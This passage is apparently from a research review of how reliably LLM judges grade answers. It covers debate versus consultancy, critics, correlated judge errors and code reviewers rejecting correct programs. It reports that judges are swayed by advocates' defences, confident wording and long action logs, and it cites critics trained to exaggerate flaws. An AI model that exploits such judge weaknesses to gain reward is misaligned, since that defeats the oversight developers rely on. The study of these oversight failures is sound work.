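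Their later results give a reason to doubt that traces labelled "verification" show how the judge reached its verdict. The reviewer found verification in 97–98% of Qwen3.5-35B's correct verdicts when a critic had also given its view. But in the June update, this judge's recall was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. Some of the drop must come from critics being wrong more often on hard problems, but Elasky and colleagues suspect that the judge was largely "rubber stamping" the critic's opinion.

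### Evidence that rejections come from bad solutions

The second half of the account, that false negatives come from a judge's own faulty solution, has better support elsewhere. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025, led by a different Zhou) tested 15 models from 2024 and 2025 as both proposers and judges on maths, general knowledge and logical reasoning. The judges saw no reference answer and often wrote their own. In one problem, the correct answer was a probability of 1/3. GPT-4o agreed that two of the six possible draws were favourable, but then settled on 1/5 and rejected the correct answer because it didn't match its own.

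If judges solve the problem themselves and compare answers, false negatives should become more common as problems get harder, and they did. Gupta and Joshi report that judges in this study rejected 0.6% of correct answers in the easiest quarter of problems and 49.0% in the hardest. The share of wrong answers that judges caught did not consistently rise or fall with difficulty. Another model labelled GPT-4o's false negatives on hard problems and found a mistake in GPT-4o's own solution in 39.1% of them. This is a large minority, so faulty solutions can't be the only cause.

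A wrong reference answer has the same effect when it comes from outside the judge. In *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026), five models graded a correct physics derivation against a false reference solution. All five marked the derivation wrong because it didn't match the reference.

### A faulty program that passes the samples

The tree program from the first section is an example of how a weak search ends in acceptance. The problem, "Construct a tree", gives two numbers, n and s. The program must build a tree with n nodes whose subtree sizes add up to s, or print "No" if no such tree exists. A node's subtree is the node and everything below it.

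The smallest possible sum is 2n − 1, because the root's subtree contains all n nodes and each of the other n − 1 nodes has a subtree of at least one node. A star, in which every other node is a child of the root, reaches this minimum. A single chain gives the largest sum, n(n + 1)/2.

The program's upper limit is correct, but its lower limit is n instead of 2n − 1. It prints "No" only if s is less than n or greater than n(n + 1)/2. For n = 3 and s = 3, it should print "No", because the smallest possible sum is 5. Since s is not less than n, the program continues, builds a star and prints "Yes".

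The published code has a second fault. When it moves down a level, it numbers the new parents one too high. With three nodes, the program lets four values of s through and handles only one of them correctly:

| s | Correct output for n = 3 | What the program prints |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | "No" | "Yes" and a star, whose sum is 5 |
| 4 | "No" | "Yes" and the same star |
| 5 | "Yes" and a star | "Yes" and a star |
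| 6 | "Yes" and a chain | "Yes", with node 3 as its own parent |

The one it gets right, n = 3 and s = 5, is the first sample input in the problem statement.

The judge, Qwen3.5-35B, traced the three sample inputs and one simple two-node case, all of which came out right. It then listed properties with a tick beside each, including tree depth and the safety of the parent numbering, and accepted the program. Its check of the numbering showed only that an index stayed within bounds, which doesn't show whether the parents are correct. The reviewing model labeled this "verification theater".

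A problem's samples mostly illustrate what the program should do, and the proposer has usually fitted its program to them already. A wrong program that reaches the judge therefore tends to pass the samples, so rerunning them adds almost no evidence. To find the lower-limit fault, the judge had to work out the smallest possible sum itself and try a value below it. It did this, with n = 3 and s = 3, only after a critic pointed to the star.

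Even an input that exposes the bug doesn't help if the judge expects the wrong output. Before it made that argument, the same critic had traced the program on n = 2 and s = 2. The only tree with two nodes has a sum of 3, so the program should print "No". The critic wrote down "Yes" as the expected output, found that the program printed "Yes", and recorded a match.

Judges also rely on weak signs of success in work unrelated to code or puzzles. Confident wording swayed Advani's judges of customer-service agents. In AppWorld, where the judges saw only a log of the agent's actions, they took long and varied logs as a sign of success. Many of the failed agents had looked up a lot of information but changed nothing. The judges did poorly even when told in one prompt that looking things up cannot complete a task that requires a change.

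*What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) gave judges documents to check for outdated content, along with a record meant to help. When the record had gaps, the judges missed faults that they had caught from the texts alone. When warned that the record was incomplete, or given a prompt that lent it less authority, Gemini and GPT-5.5 caught most or all of these faults again, and Claude caught seven of eight. But all three also went back to raising about as many false alarms as they had without the record. They seem to have switched from trusting the record to trusting their own reading, without weighing one against the other. A fourth judge, Gemma, barely changed and caught at most 5 of the 24 faults in the record's gaps. With so few cases, the experiment could detect only large effects.

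In an earlier study, from February 2026, Elasky and Nakasako had two models argue for their own answers. When both answers were wrong, judges also tended to endorse an argument that sounded plausible. Faulty labels could produce part of this pattern, as they did on BigCodeBench.

### Wrong answers from stronger models are harder to catch

How hard a judge has to search for an error depends on which model wrote the answer. Zhou and colleagues measured the true negative rate, the fraction of wrong answers a judge rejects. On maths problems, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong answers written by Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those written by Qwen3-32B, a much stronger model. Its false positive rate, the fraction of wrong answers it accepted, therefore rose from 32% to 83%.

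To keep the comparison fair, it included only problems that every proposer had answered wrongly at least once. The decline appeared in all three subject areas and with nearly every judge. It also persisted with other prompts, a much larger judge, and judges that reason at length before answering.

Their explanation is that weaker models make mistakes that are easier to see. They had a model check 98,782 wrong answers for self-contradiction, basic errors of arithmetic or fact, and missing final answers. All of these faults were less common in the stronger models' wrong answers. A judge looking for errors can catch a contradiction without understanding the problem, but to catch a consistent argument from a false premise, it must check whether the premise is true.

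In one example, two people each pick one of the first six primes at random, and the task is to find the probability that their sum is even. The only even prime is 2, so the sum is even if both pick 2 or both pick an odd prime, which covers 1 + 25 = 26 of the 36 combinations. Llama-3.1-8B listed the cases correctly, but then added the odd sums to the even ones and gave a probability of 1. The judge, Qwen2.5-72B, noticed the contradiction, worked out 26/36 and rejected the answer. GPT-4o left out the case where both people pick 2 and gave 25/36. Qwen2.5-72B accepted this tidy solution and repeated its claim that both numbers had to be odd, although it had found the right answer when judging Llama-3.1-8B.

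The drop from 68% to 17% may overstate the effect. If the answer key is wrong, a correct answer can be counted as a mistake, and a judge is right to accept it. Such answers will make up a larger share of a strong model's apparent mistakes than of a weak model's. Zhou and colleagues used several programs and two models to avoid marking equivalent answers wrong, but that doesn't help when the key is mistaken. Still, the lower frequency of visible faults suggests that much of the decline is real.

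### Judges make the same mistakes as each other

If judges missed flaws at random, a second judge would catch many of the flaws that the first one missed. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested this with nine models from seven developers. Their task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and the correct label was the majority choice of 100 people. For each pair of judges, Kohli calculated the correlation between their errors, and then used the average to estimate how many independent judges the panel was worth:

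Effective votes = k / [1 + (k − 1)·φ]

Here k is the number of judges and φ is their average correlation. With k = 9 and φ = 0.391, the panel is equivalent to 2.18 independent votes. Adding judges with the same average correlation would raise this number toward 1/φ, or about 2.6, so it could never reach three.

All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, this would have happened on fewer than one item. The majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. A majority vote of independent judges with the same individual error rates should have been right about 94% of the time. Hard items make errors coincide, but differences in difficulty, measured by how much the human labellers disagreed, explained only 6.8% of the shortfall.

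Results from school maths are closer to the case of rewards than results from judging whether one sentence follows from another. Before Zhou did any training, judges from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families accepted 65%, 48% and 76% of one model's wrong answers. All three accepted the same wrong answer 44% of the time, compared with about 24% (0.65 × 0.48 × 0.76) if their errors had been independent. Requiring a unanimous vote still helps, but much less than the individual rates would suggest.

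Errors that judges share can be too harsh as well as too lenient. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compares LLM judges with Jev, a model that returns only probabilities for a fixed set of answers and writes no reasoning. On the errors Jev was most confident about, the LLM judges gave the same wrong verdict 96.0% of the time, compared with 50.3% expected if their errors were independent. But on six of the seven sets that used graded scales, Jev and all the LLM judges gave lower scores on average than the human raters. Many of the shared errors were therefore too harsh, or reflected rating customs that nobody had told the judges about.

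A judge is most prone to false positives when it shares the proposer's misunderstandings, because it then finds the proposer's mistakes convincing. Lu and colleagues found that judges from a different model family were more reliable than models checking their own work. Gozel traced one such overlap to a specific misunderstanding. When Claude Opus 4.8 tried the range-merging task itself, it succeeded in only one of three attempts, and its programs contained versions of the error it had praised as a judge. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller and cheaper model, succeeded in all three. With Haiku as the judge under the original procedure, only 4 of the 96 programs in a run scored highly and failed the hidden tests, compared with 90 and 93 with Opus. This is one task with three attempts per model, and the search produced different programs for each judge, but the results suggest that whether a judge shares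 a particular misunderstanding can matter more than its overall capability.

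## How an advocate raises false endorsements and an independent critic lowers them

A judge that reads the proposer's defence of an answer tends to accept more answers, both right and wrong. Elasky and colleagues found that this effect was large on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles and small or absent on code. A critic that was free to disagree reduced false endorsements for three of the five judges. One of those three, Opus 4.5, still endorsed wrong answers slightly more often even with the critic than when it saw only the answer.

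The next table restates their results as error rates. Each cell gives the false positive rate in percent, then the false negative rate, with Youden's J in brackets. The code rows are approximate.

| Judge | Answer only | Consultancy | Answer and critic's opening | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, puzzles | 41 / 16 (0.43) | 49 / 1 (0.50) | 24 / 0 (0.76) | 22 / 0 (0.78) |
| Opus 4.5, puzzles | 40 / 35 (0.25) | 70 / 4 (0.26) | 49 / 1 (0.50) | 47 / 1 (0.52) |
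| Qwen3.5-35B, code | 64 / 6 (0.29) | 61 / 5 (0.34) | 30 / 5 (0.65) | 33 / 5 (0.62) |
| gpt-oss-20B, code | 40 / 5 (0.54) | 42 / 7 (0.51) | 46 / 5 (0.49) | 42 / 5 (0.53) |
| Qwen3-4B, code | 32 / 21 (0.46) | 38 / 16 (0.46) | 32 / 17 (0.51) | 43 / 11 (0.46) |

The 41% for Gemini 3 Flash corrects the 36% given earlier, which assumed that 75 of the 120 answers were correct, as in the other formats. The published error counts match Gemini's macro-F1 score if 81 answers were correct, but not if 75 were. Two other breakdowns in the paper also fit 81. The counts are probably right, since the paper also mentions that one Gemini comparison did not always use the same answers.

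### What the proposer's defence changes

The comparison is cleaner for Opus 4.5 because it graded the same 119 answers with and without the defence. The defence changed 42 of its verdicts, 39 of them from rejection to acceptance. False negatives fell from 21.0% to 2.5% of all answers, and false positives rose from 16.0% to 27.7%. Gemini 3 Flash's results moved in the same direction.

Whether this is an improvement depends on the measure. Opus 4.5 made fewer errors in total, 36 instead of 44, but its J barely moved because the false positive rate rose about as much as the false negative rate fell. Reward precision dropped from 71% to 68%, so a policy trained on these verdicts would have earned a larger share of its reward from wrong answers.

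On code, the defence changed each judge's false positives by at most 2% of all answers. Qwen3.5-35B changed its verdict on 115 programs, but 58 changes were toward acceptance and 57 toward rejection.

One possible reason is that a puzzle answer is just a grid, so the judge learns from the defence which rule the proposer had in mind, whereas a program already shows how it works. But different models judged the puzzles and the code, so the experiments can't separate the effect of the task type from the effect of the judge.

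The maths results suggest that code may be the exception. In the June update, Elasky and colleagues report that the defence lowered macro-F1 in all three maths pairings, by 7 to 11 points compared with showing the judge only the answer. They don't give error counts, but they concluded from reading transcripts that full consultancy produced much more false agreement with their less capable models.

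### The same shift in other judges and in people

An independent experiment found a similar shift in a different kind of judge. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models that read both images and text. The models graded answers to questions about medical images, charts and pictures that tend to make models hallucinate. Each model graded the same 180 answers, 96 of them wrong, with and without an explanation.

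| What accompanied the answer | Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 57.6% | 23.3% |
| A plain justification | 70.3% | 12.6% |
| The reasoning that produced the answer | 71.4% | 11.7% |
| A deliberately persuasive argument | 70.1% | 12.6% |

The persuasive arguments used 41 techniques, including threats, and on average they worked no better than a plain justification. The judges became more lenient only when the explanation supported the answer they were judging. Generic filler made them slightly stricter, and an explanation taken from another question made them much stricter.

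Cai and colleagues used signal detection theory to separate leniency from ability. The theory assumes that a judge gives each answer an internal score and accepts every answer that scores above a threshold. The measure d′ is how far apart the scores of correct and wrong answers lie, and c is the position of the threshold. Explanations lowered the threshold for 12 of the 14 judges, while average d′ showed no clear change. Accuracy fell by less than two points, because the judges also accepted more correct answers.

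The same formulas give a somewhat different result for Opus 4.5 on the puzzles, where the threshold dropped from about −0.1 to −1.1 but d′ also rose, from about 0.6 to 1.2. The defence therefore helped this judge tell right answers from wrong ones, but the extra leniency cancelled out the gain in J. If the threshold had stayed where it was, J would have risen to about 0.45.

Knowing the right answer only partly protects a judge from persuasive arguments. Cai and colleagues also wrote deliberately wrong answers to 70 easy questions that the judges answered correctly 93% of the time. Persuasive arguments still raised the share of wrong answers accepted from 16% to 23%. But two judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, accepted fewer wrong answers in the main test when given an explanation.

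People may respond similarly. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, asked high-school graduates to judge AI answers to science and maths problems from a hard Indian entrance exam. Participants accepted 54.2% of the wrong answers when they saw only the answer, 58.0% when they also read an argument for it, and 46.9% when they read arguments on both sides. Each condition had only 25 participants and about 100 judgements of wrong answers, so these differences could be due to chance. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reports that hearing a single consultant tended to make people more confident about COVID-19 claims whether or not they were right.

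### What a critic adds

Compared with consultancy, full debate reduced false positives by 10.0% of all answers for Gemini 3 Flash, 9.2% for Opus 4.5 and 7.3% for Qwen3.5-35B. False negatives changed by less than 2% of all answers for each judge. The other two judges, gpt-oss-20B and Qwen3-4B, showed no such reduction.

Comparing debate with consultancy makes debate look better, though, because consultancy had raised the false positives of both puzzle judges. Compared with answer-only judging, debate still roughly halved the false positive rates of Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3.5-35B. For Opus 4.5, debate raised false positives from 16.0% to 18.5% of all answers. Opus 4.5 still improved greatly because it accepted correct answers that it had previously rejected. These additional correct acceptances far outnumbered the additional wrong ones, so reward precision rose from 71% to 76%.

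Whether debate helped on maths also depends on the baseline. Elasky and colleagues count gpt-oss on maths as a success because the judge's macro-F1 was 0.75 with debate and 0.68 with consultancy, but the judge also scored 0.75 from the answer alone. Across all eight pairings, full debate beat answer-only judging by 15 to 19 points in three and by 5 points in one. The difference was about one point or less in another three, and debate was 5 points worse for Qwen3-4B on maths.

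In the four-quadrant puzzle from the previous section, the judge, Opus 4.5, accepted the wrong grid when it saw only the proposer's argument. In debate, the critic objected that the grid contained the input more than once, but later dropped the objection. The judge checked the objection against the worked examples anyway, found that the input should appear only once, and rejected the grid. The critic only had to point out something the judge could check but had not checked. It didn't need to solve the puzzle or maintain its objection.

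False negatives stayed low because the critics rarely objected to correct answers. Such objections made up 0.8% to 1.7% of all critic verdicts on the puzzles and 3.0% to 10.7% on code. Elasky and colleagues suggest that a puzzle's worked examples make an invented rule hard to defend, while an invented account of what a program does can look convincing to a judge that cannot run the program. In one case, a critic traced a correct program by hand, skipped a step that reduced a counter, and reported the wrong output. When the proposer pointed out the skipped step, the critic repeated the same trace.

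It probably matters that the critic is free to agree. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Brown-Cohen and Kenton describe critics that were trained to always attack the answer, and that used capital letters and claims of "catastrophic" flaws to persuade the judge.

The critic in these experiments is another copy of the proposer, so it is independent only in that it examines the answer separately and gains nothing from defending it. Even this limited independence may help. *ProofCouncil* (2026), which describes a system of AI agents for open mathematical problems, reports that on one problem a critic that had followed the work accepted intermediate versions of an incomplete solution seven times, while a critic that started fresh rejected all of them. This comparison covers only one problem, and critics in the same run also accepted one wrong solution and kept rejecting another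 that human referees considered correct apart from minor revisions.

### When a critic helps

Elasky and colleagues propose that for a critic to be useful, it must be better than the judge at telling correct answers from wrong ones, and the judge must check the critic's claims instead of repeating them. The next table shows the evidence for both conditions. The scores are macro-F1, and the last two columns show how often the judge did its own checking when it reached a correct verdict.

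| Judge | Judge alone | Critic | Gain from critic's opening over answer only | Gain from debate over consultancy | Checking, no critic | Checking, with critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B, code | 0.66 | 0.86 | +18.5 points | +14.0 | 94–99% | 97–98% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, puzzles | 0.72 | 0.90 | +17.7 | +14.0 | 78–88% | 91–100% |
| Opus 4.5, puzzles | 0.62 | 0.74 | +14.0 | +15.7 | 98–100% | 100% |
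| Qwen3-4B, code | 0.73 | 0.74 | +2.3 | −0.2 | 61–67% | 25–53% |
| gpt-oss-20B, code | 0.79 | 0.73 | −1.6 | +1.4 | 67–82% | 16–31% |

In line with the first condition, the gain from the critic's opening statement rose with the critic's lead over the judge across all five pairings. A more familiar measure, how much better a model is at checking answers than at producing them, doesn't predict which judges benefit. All five critics were better at checking, including the two that didn't help.

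But the fit is less impressive because a judge that simply copied the critic's verdicts would produce it too. That judge would end up with the critic's score, so its gain would equal the critic's lead over its original score. For Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3.5-35B, the gain is within about one point of that lead.

The evidence for the second condition is weaker. Both judges that stopped checking had critics that could add little or nothing, so no pairing tests a judge that doesn't check with a much better critic. If gpt-oss-20B had copied its critic, its macro-F1 would have dropped by about six points. It dropped by less than two, so this judge lost little by not following the critic more closely.

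Individual transcripts make a better case. In the earlier example, which comes from a full debate, gpt-oss-20B invented a special case for the input 0 after the critic had named that input as the one that broke the program. The critic got the program's output wrong, but the judge would still have found the bug if it had followed up the objection.

A judge with a high checking rate can still be misled by a bad critic. Qwen3.5-35B has one of the best checking records in the table, but its recall fell 41 points when the critic was wrong, compared with 34 for gpt-oss-20B and 25 for Qwen3-4B. Elasky and colleagues warn against comparing these figures across pairings, because a better critic's mistakes fall on harder problems. Still, the figures give no sign that the judge with the higher checking rate was harder to mislead.

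A critic that is too weak can become a second advocate. *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (2026) describes a weak reviewer that often restated a solution in polished language and declared it correct without checking the argument. Its examples were chosen for clarity, so they don't show how common this is.

### A stronger judge, a second advocate and more speeches

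If a critic helps because it is more capable than the judge, it should help a stronger judge less. Elasky and colleagues tested this by giving the same code transcripts to a stronger judge, replacing Qwen3.5-35B with Qwen3.5-122B, the model that had written both sides. Debate's gain over consultancy shrank from 14.0 points to 3.3.

The debates remained as useful in absolute terms. Macro-F1 in debate stayed at about 0.83 or 0.84, while the larger judge's score rose from 0.66 to 0.80 for the answer alone and from 0.69 to 0.81 in consultancy. Removing the sceptical instructions from the judge's prompt had a similar effect. Without them, the gain was 7.3 points for the smaller judge and 1.9 for the larger one, though the 1.9 could be chance.

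The smaller judge may not be needed, since the critic's own verdicts on code scored 0.86, compared with 0.85 for the judge that read the critic's opening. A commenter on the forum post said that the setup "just sounds like a scaffolded grader" and that the important test was an adversarial one. The usual argument for a separate, weaker judge is that developers may not trust a model as strong as the policy to grade it. But the judge only adds protection if it can overrule a critic that is wrong, and when the critic was wrong, Qwen3.5-35B's recall was below one half.

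Debate doesn't seem to help simply by giving the judge more to read. As a control on the code tasks, Elasky and colleagues used two consultants, each of which wrote and defended its own solution without seeing the other's. Macro-F1 was 2.1 points higher than with a single consultant for Qwen3.5-35B, which could be chance, and 5.6 points lower for Qwen3-4B. They didn't run this control on the puzzles.

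For the three judges that benefited from a critic, further speeches from the proposer and critic rarely changed the verdict, which was the same after the full debate as after the critic's opening in 94% to 99% of cases. The full debate cost about twice as much for Opus, at $1.55 per puzzle instead of $0.76, and nearly three times as much for the larger Qwen pair.

Qwen3-4B was the exception. The extra speeches moved 104 of its verdicts from rejection to acceptance and only 28 the other way. Its false positives rose and its false negatives fell, much as one would expect from adding an advocate. The extra speeches include the proposer's defence, which this judge may have given more weight than the critic's reply.

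These results come from models with no training in debate. If developers trained the debaters to win, later speeches might become more useful or more misleading.

### Does macro-F1 favour debate?

The same commenter objected that macro-F1 might make debate look better than it is. The measure tends to be higher for judges whose verdicts are more evenly divided between "correct" and "wrong", and consultancy pushes judges toward "correct". Suppose half the answers are correct and two judges guess at random, one accepting half of them and the other accepting 90%. Both have an accuracy of 50% and a J of 0, but their macro-F1 scores are 0.50 and about 0.40, respectively.

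The objection to the measure is sound, but its effect here is small. Elasky and colleagues calculated what random guessing would score at the acceptance rates they observed on code. Qwen3.5-35B accepted 79.0% of answers in debate and 86.4% in consultancy. Random guessing at those rates would score 0.498 and 0.487, a difference that accounts for about one point of the 14-point gain. For Opus 4.5, which accepted 78% and 86%, the difference accounts for about two of the 15.7 points gained.

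The raw error counts, which don't depend on macro-F1, support the same conclusion. Gemini 3 Flash made 23 errors under consultancy and 10 under debate, while Opus 4.5 made 36 under consultancy and 23 under debate. Qwen3.5-35B's error rate fell from 19.5% to 12.1%. For the two judges that didn't benefit from debate, the differences in accuracy were about one point and could be due to chance.

The choice of measure matters more when comparing consultancy with answer-only judging. For Opus 4.5, the defence raised accuracy from 63% to 70% but slightly lowered macro-F1, from 0.621 to 0.615. Accuracy rose because the judge made fewer errors in total, while macro-F1 fell because the judge recognized far fewer of the wrong answers.

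### Earlier experiments and the February result

Earlier research on debate had produced mixed results. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan et al., 2024) found that debate helped when the judge could not see a text that the debaters could quote. Part of the benefit there may come from giving the judge evidence it would otherwise lack. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton et al., 2024) extended the tests to mathematics, coding, logic and images. Debate beat consultancy on every task when the consultant was randomly assigned a side to argue, so many consultants defended wrong answers. Elasky and colleagues describe the effects of debate as weak or absent in the settings closest to their own, where the judge sees the whole problem.

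In February 2026, Elasky and Nakasako, two members of the same team, reported that debate could make false endorsements far more common. They had two copies of GPT-5-mini each write a program and argue for it, with the weaker GPT-5-nano as the judge. The judge could endorse both programs, one or neither. Its false positive rate was 30% when it saw only the programs, 39% in consultancy, where each proposer defended its own program without interaction, and 90% after a debate. When both programs were wrong, the judge's verdicts were right 62% of the time in consultancy and 11% in debate.

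The February post attributed the increase in false endorsements to credulous judges. A judge that hears two confident debaters answer each other's objections may conclude that at least one must be right. In May, a paper by Elasky and colleagues instead attributed the increase to faulty tests and ambiguous task descriptions, and said the earlier work had done the same. That doesn't match the February post's explanation or its description of experiments on BigCodeBench+ 0.1.0, a version the team had already cleaned. The May paper names version 0.1.2 of the original benchmark.

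Faulty tests could explain part of the increase. To explain most of it, however, an extreme share of the "wrong" programs would have to be correct. Let q be that share, and suppose that the judge accepted all of them after a debate. Its true false positive rate, x, would then satisfy:

q + (1 − q)·x = 0.90

If half of the failed programs were actually correct, x would still be 80%. For x to be as low as 30%, about 86% of them would have to be correct. This is possible, because the proposers solved most of the tasks and their failures may have been mostly on the faulty tasks. But the team doesn't report how many of the failed programs were correct, or a rerun of the two-proposer debates on the fully repaired benchmark.

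Faulty code tests also can't explain the February results on ARC-AGI, an easier predecessor of the May puzzles, because an answer there is correct only if the whole grid matches. With one proposer and one critic, GPT-5-nano's verdicts were right 72.6% of the time in debate and 78.0% in consultancy. When the debaters wrote four versions of each speech and submitted the highest-scoring one, accuracy rose to 80.1% in debate and fell to 75.0% in consultancy. Argument quality and judge ability may therefore explain some of the difference between February and May. The switch from two proposers to a proposer and a critic may explain more of it, since the team dropped the older format after finding that it gave the debaters no incentive to engage with each other.

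## When rejections of correct answers catch up or dominate

False positives made up less than 70% of the judge's errors in six of the 20 combinations that Elasky and colleagues tested, and less than half in only three of those six. Chance could explain all three. Studies of code review found clearer reversals, with models rejecting between 23% and 92% of correct programs.

### The six exceptions

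The counts and rates below follow from the published percentages by arithmetic and are approximate.

| Judge and format | False positives | False negatives | False positive share | FPR | FNR | Share if half the answers were correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, answer only | 16 | 13 | 55% | 41% | 16% | 72% |
| Opus 4.5, answer only | 19 | 25 | 43% | 40% | 35% | 54% |
| Qwen3-4B, answer only | 112 | 136 | 45% | 32% | 21% | 61% |
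| Qwen3-4B, consultancy | 151 | 117 | 56% | 38% | 16% | 71% |
| Qwen3-4B, answer and critic's opening | 110 | 113 | 49% | 32% | 17% | 65% |
| Qwen3-4B, full debate | 147 | 74 | 67% | 43% | 11% | 79% |

The last column, FPR / (FPR + FNR), is also the success rate at which the two errors would be equally common.

Gemini 3 Flash made only 29 errors when it saw the answer alone. The 95% confidence interval for its share runs from about 38% to 72%, so its errors here could lean toward accepting wrong answers, as in most cases, or toward rejecting correct ones.

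Opus 4.5 judged 119 puzzle answers, of which 72 (60.5%) were correct. It accepted 19 of the 47 wrong answers (40%) and rejected 25 of the 72 correct ones (35%). These rates are similar, and with so few puzzles the difference could be chance. The judge made more wrongful rejections than wrongful acceptances because most of the answers were correct. At the same error rates, if the proposer had solved fewer than 54% of the puzzles, most of the judge's errors would have been accepting wrong answers.

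Qwen3-4B is a different case because it judged almost 1,000 programs. When it saw only the answer, it accepted about 112 of 344 wrong programs and rejected about 136 of 645 correct ones. The 11-point gap between those rates is too large to be due to chance, so this judge was lenient even though it rejected more correct programs than it accepted wrong ones. When it also saw the critic's opening, the two error counts were nearly equal, at 110 and 113. In consultancy and full debate, where it also read the proposer's defence, most of its errors were again acceptances of wrong programs.

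So in all six cells the false positive rate was the higher of the two, although for Opus 4.5 the difference is small.

Gemini 2.5 Pro, the strictest judge of student feedback in the study by Jain and colleagues, fits the same description. It was almost three times as likely to accept a given piece of invalid feedback as to reject a given piece of valid feedback. Yet only about 19% of its errors were false positives, because just 7.5% of the feedback was invalid. The two errors would have been equally common if 26% had been invalid.

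### A missing advocate, a hard task or a weak judge

Elasky and colleagues attribute the results in the two puzzle cells to what the judge was given to read. With no arguments to read, the judge relied on its own derivation and sometimes reached a wrong rule that excluded the right grid. Opus 4.5's false rejections almost disappeared once it also read the proposer's defence or the critic's opening, which supports this explanation.

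But gpt-oss-20B and Qwen3.5-35B also judged answers without any argument, and false positives made up 78% and 79% of their errors. Both judged code and could solve more than half of the problems themselves, so the effect of having no advocate can't be separated from the effects of the task type and the judge's own ability.

The next table extends the earlier comparison of ability and false rejections from the puzzle judges to the code judges. The third column shows the lowest false negative rate a judge could have if it accepted correct answers only on tasks it could solve itself.

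| Judge, answer only | Tasks it solves alone | Lowest FNR if it accepted only those | Actual FNR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, puzzles | 12.5% | 81% | 16% |
| Opus 4.5, puzzles | 28.8% | 52% | 35% |
| Qwen3-4B, code | 52.0% | 20% | 21% |
| gpt-oss-20B, code | 59.0% | 13% | 5% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, code | 65.2% | 12% | 6% |

The three judges that solved the fewest tasks rejected the most correct answers, but ability alone can't explain the rejection rates. Gemini 3 Flash solved less than half as many puzzles as Opus 4.5 but rejected fewer correct grids. Qwen3-4B and gpt-oss-20B solved similar numbers of problems, yet Qwen3-4B's false negative rate was about four times as high.

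Qwen3-4B is the only judge whose rejections reach the level in the third column. The transcripts suggest that it wasn't consistently solving the problems and rejecting whatever it couldn't reproduce. The model that reviewed the transcripts labeled 30–75% of this judge's correct rejections "lucky", depending on the format, because the judge had not done the work to justify them. A judge that rejects wrong programs without good grounds probably rejects some correct ones in the same way.

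Strictness also varies within a single model. Qwen3.5-35B rejected about 6% of Qwen3.5-122B's correct programs when acting as a judge, but disagreed with about 16% of its own correct programs when acting as a critic in another pairing. The problems came from the same collection, but the instructions and the programs both differed, so the comparison doesn't show which difference caused the gap.

Zhou and colleagues have much better data on difficulty. They rated each problem by how often 15 models solved it, so the rating doesn't depend on any one judge. The false negative rate was 0.6% in the easiest quarter of problems and 49.0% in the hardest. On problems of medium difficulty, judging improved along with the judge's own ability to solve problems, but on easy ones it had already levelled off.

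False rejections can cluster on hard problems without being the majority of errors there, because hard problems also produce more wrong answers for a judge to accept. Suppose that 20% of answers are correct in the hardest quarter of problems and 95% in the easiest. Among 1,000 answers to the hardest problems, a false negative rate of 49.0% produces 98 false rejections, and accepting 12% of the 800 wrong answers would produce about as many false acceptances. Among 1,000 answers to the easiest problems, a false negative rate of 0.6% produces about six false rejections, and accepting 11% of the 50 wrong answers would match them. The false negative rate is about 80 times higher on the hardest problems, but the false positive rate at which the two kinds of error are equally common is almost the same in both groups.

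### Reviewers that reject correct code

In the cases so far, rejections caught up mainly because most answers were correct. But Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, report judges that were more likely to reject a given correct program than to accept a given faulty one.

The study used more than 700 programming tasks from three benchmarks. HumanEval and MBPP consist mostly of short Python functions, and QuixBugs is a small set of algorithms with known defects. Each task came with one correct and one faulty program, so half of the answers were correct and the false positive share depended only on the judge's error rates. Five models judged whether each program met its description, without running it.

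The shortest prompt asked only for "Yes" or "No". A second prompt also asked for an explanation. The longest asked for a verdict, then for an explanation and a corrected program if the verdict was "No". Each cell below gives the false positive rate, then the false negative rate, in percent.

| Judge | HumanEval, verdict only | HumanEval, verdict, explanation and fix | MBPP, verdict only | MBPP, verdict, explanation and fix |
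|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2 / 26 | 0 / 73 | 4 / 36 | about 0 / 88 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 9 / 26 | 5 / 34 | 10 / 35 | 8 / 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2 / 26 | 1 / 36 | 7 / 59 | 5 / 62 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17 / 57 | 6 / 84 | 4 / 75 | 2 / 88 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 7 / 36 | 5 / 49 | 5 / 61 | 4 / 74 |

Across three benchmarks and three prompts, the false negative rate was higher than the false positive rate in 42 of 45 combinations of model, benchmark, and prompt. The other three were all on QuixBugs, where Mistral Small accepted 40% of the faulty programs under two of the prompts.

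The longer prompt made GPT-4o worse overall at telling correct programs from faulty ones. Its Youden's J fell from 0.71 to 0.27 on HumanEval and from 0.60 to about 0.12 on MBPP. GPT-4o already accepted few faulty programs, so extra strictness could hardly reduce that error, and it led the model to reject most of the correct programs.

Asking for an explanation makes a judge worse, perhaps because of how the longest prompt is written. The verdict comes before the explanation, so the explanation cannot inform it. The prompt also contains two steps that apply only if the program is wrong, which may hint that it is. GPT-4o's output fits this reading. In 61 cases its explanation contradicted its verdict, and in 93% of those it had rejected the program and then described it as correct. Of Gemini 2.0 Flash's 147 contradictions, 88% were the reverse, acceptances followed by a list of faults. GPT-4o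 also identified the contradictions, so these counts depend on its judgment.

### What the reviewers objected to

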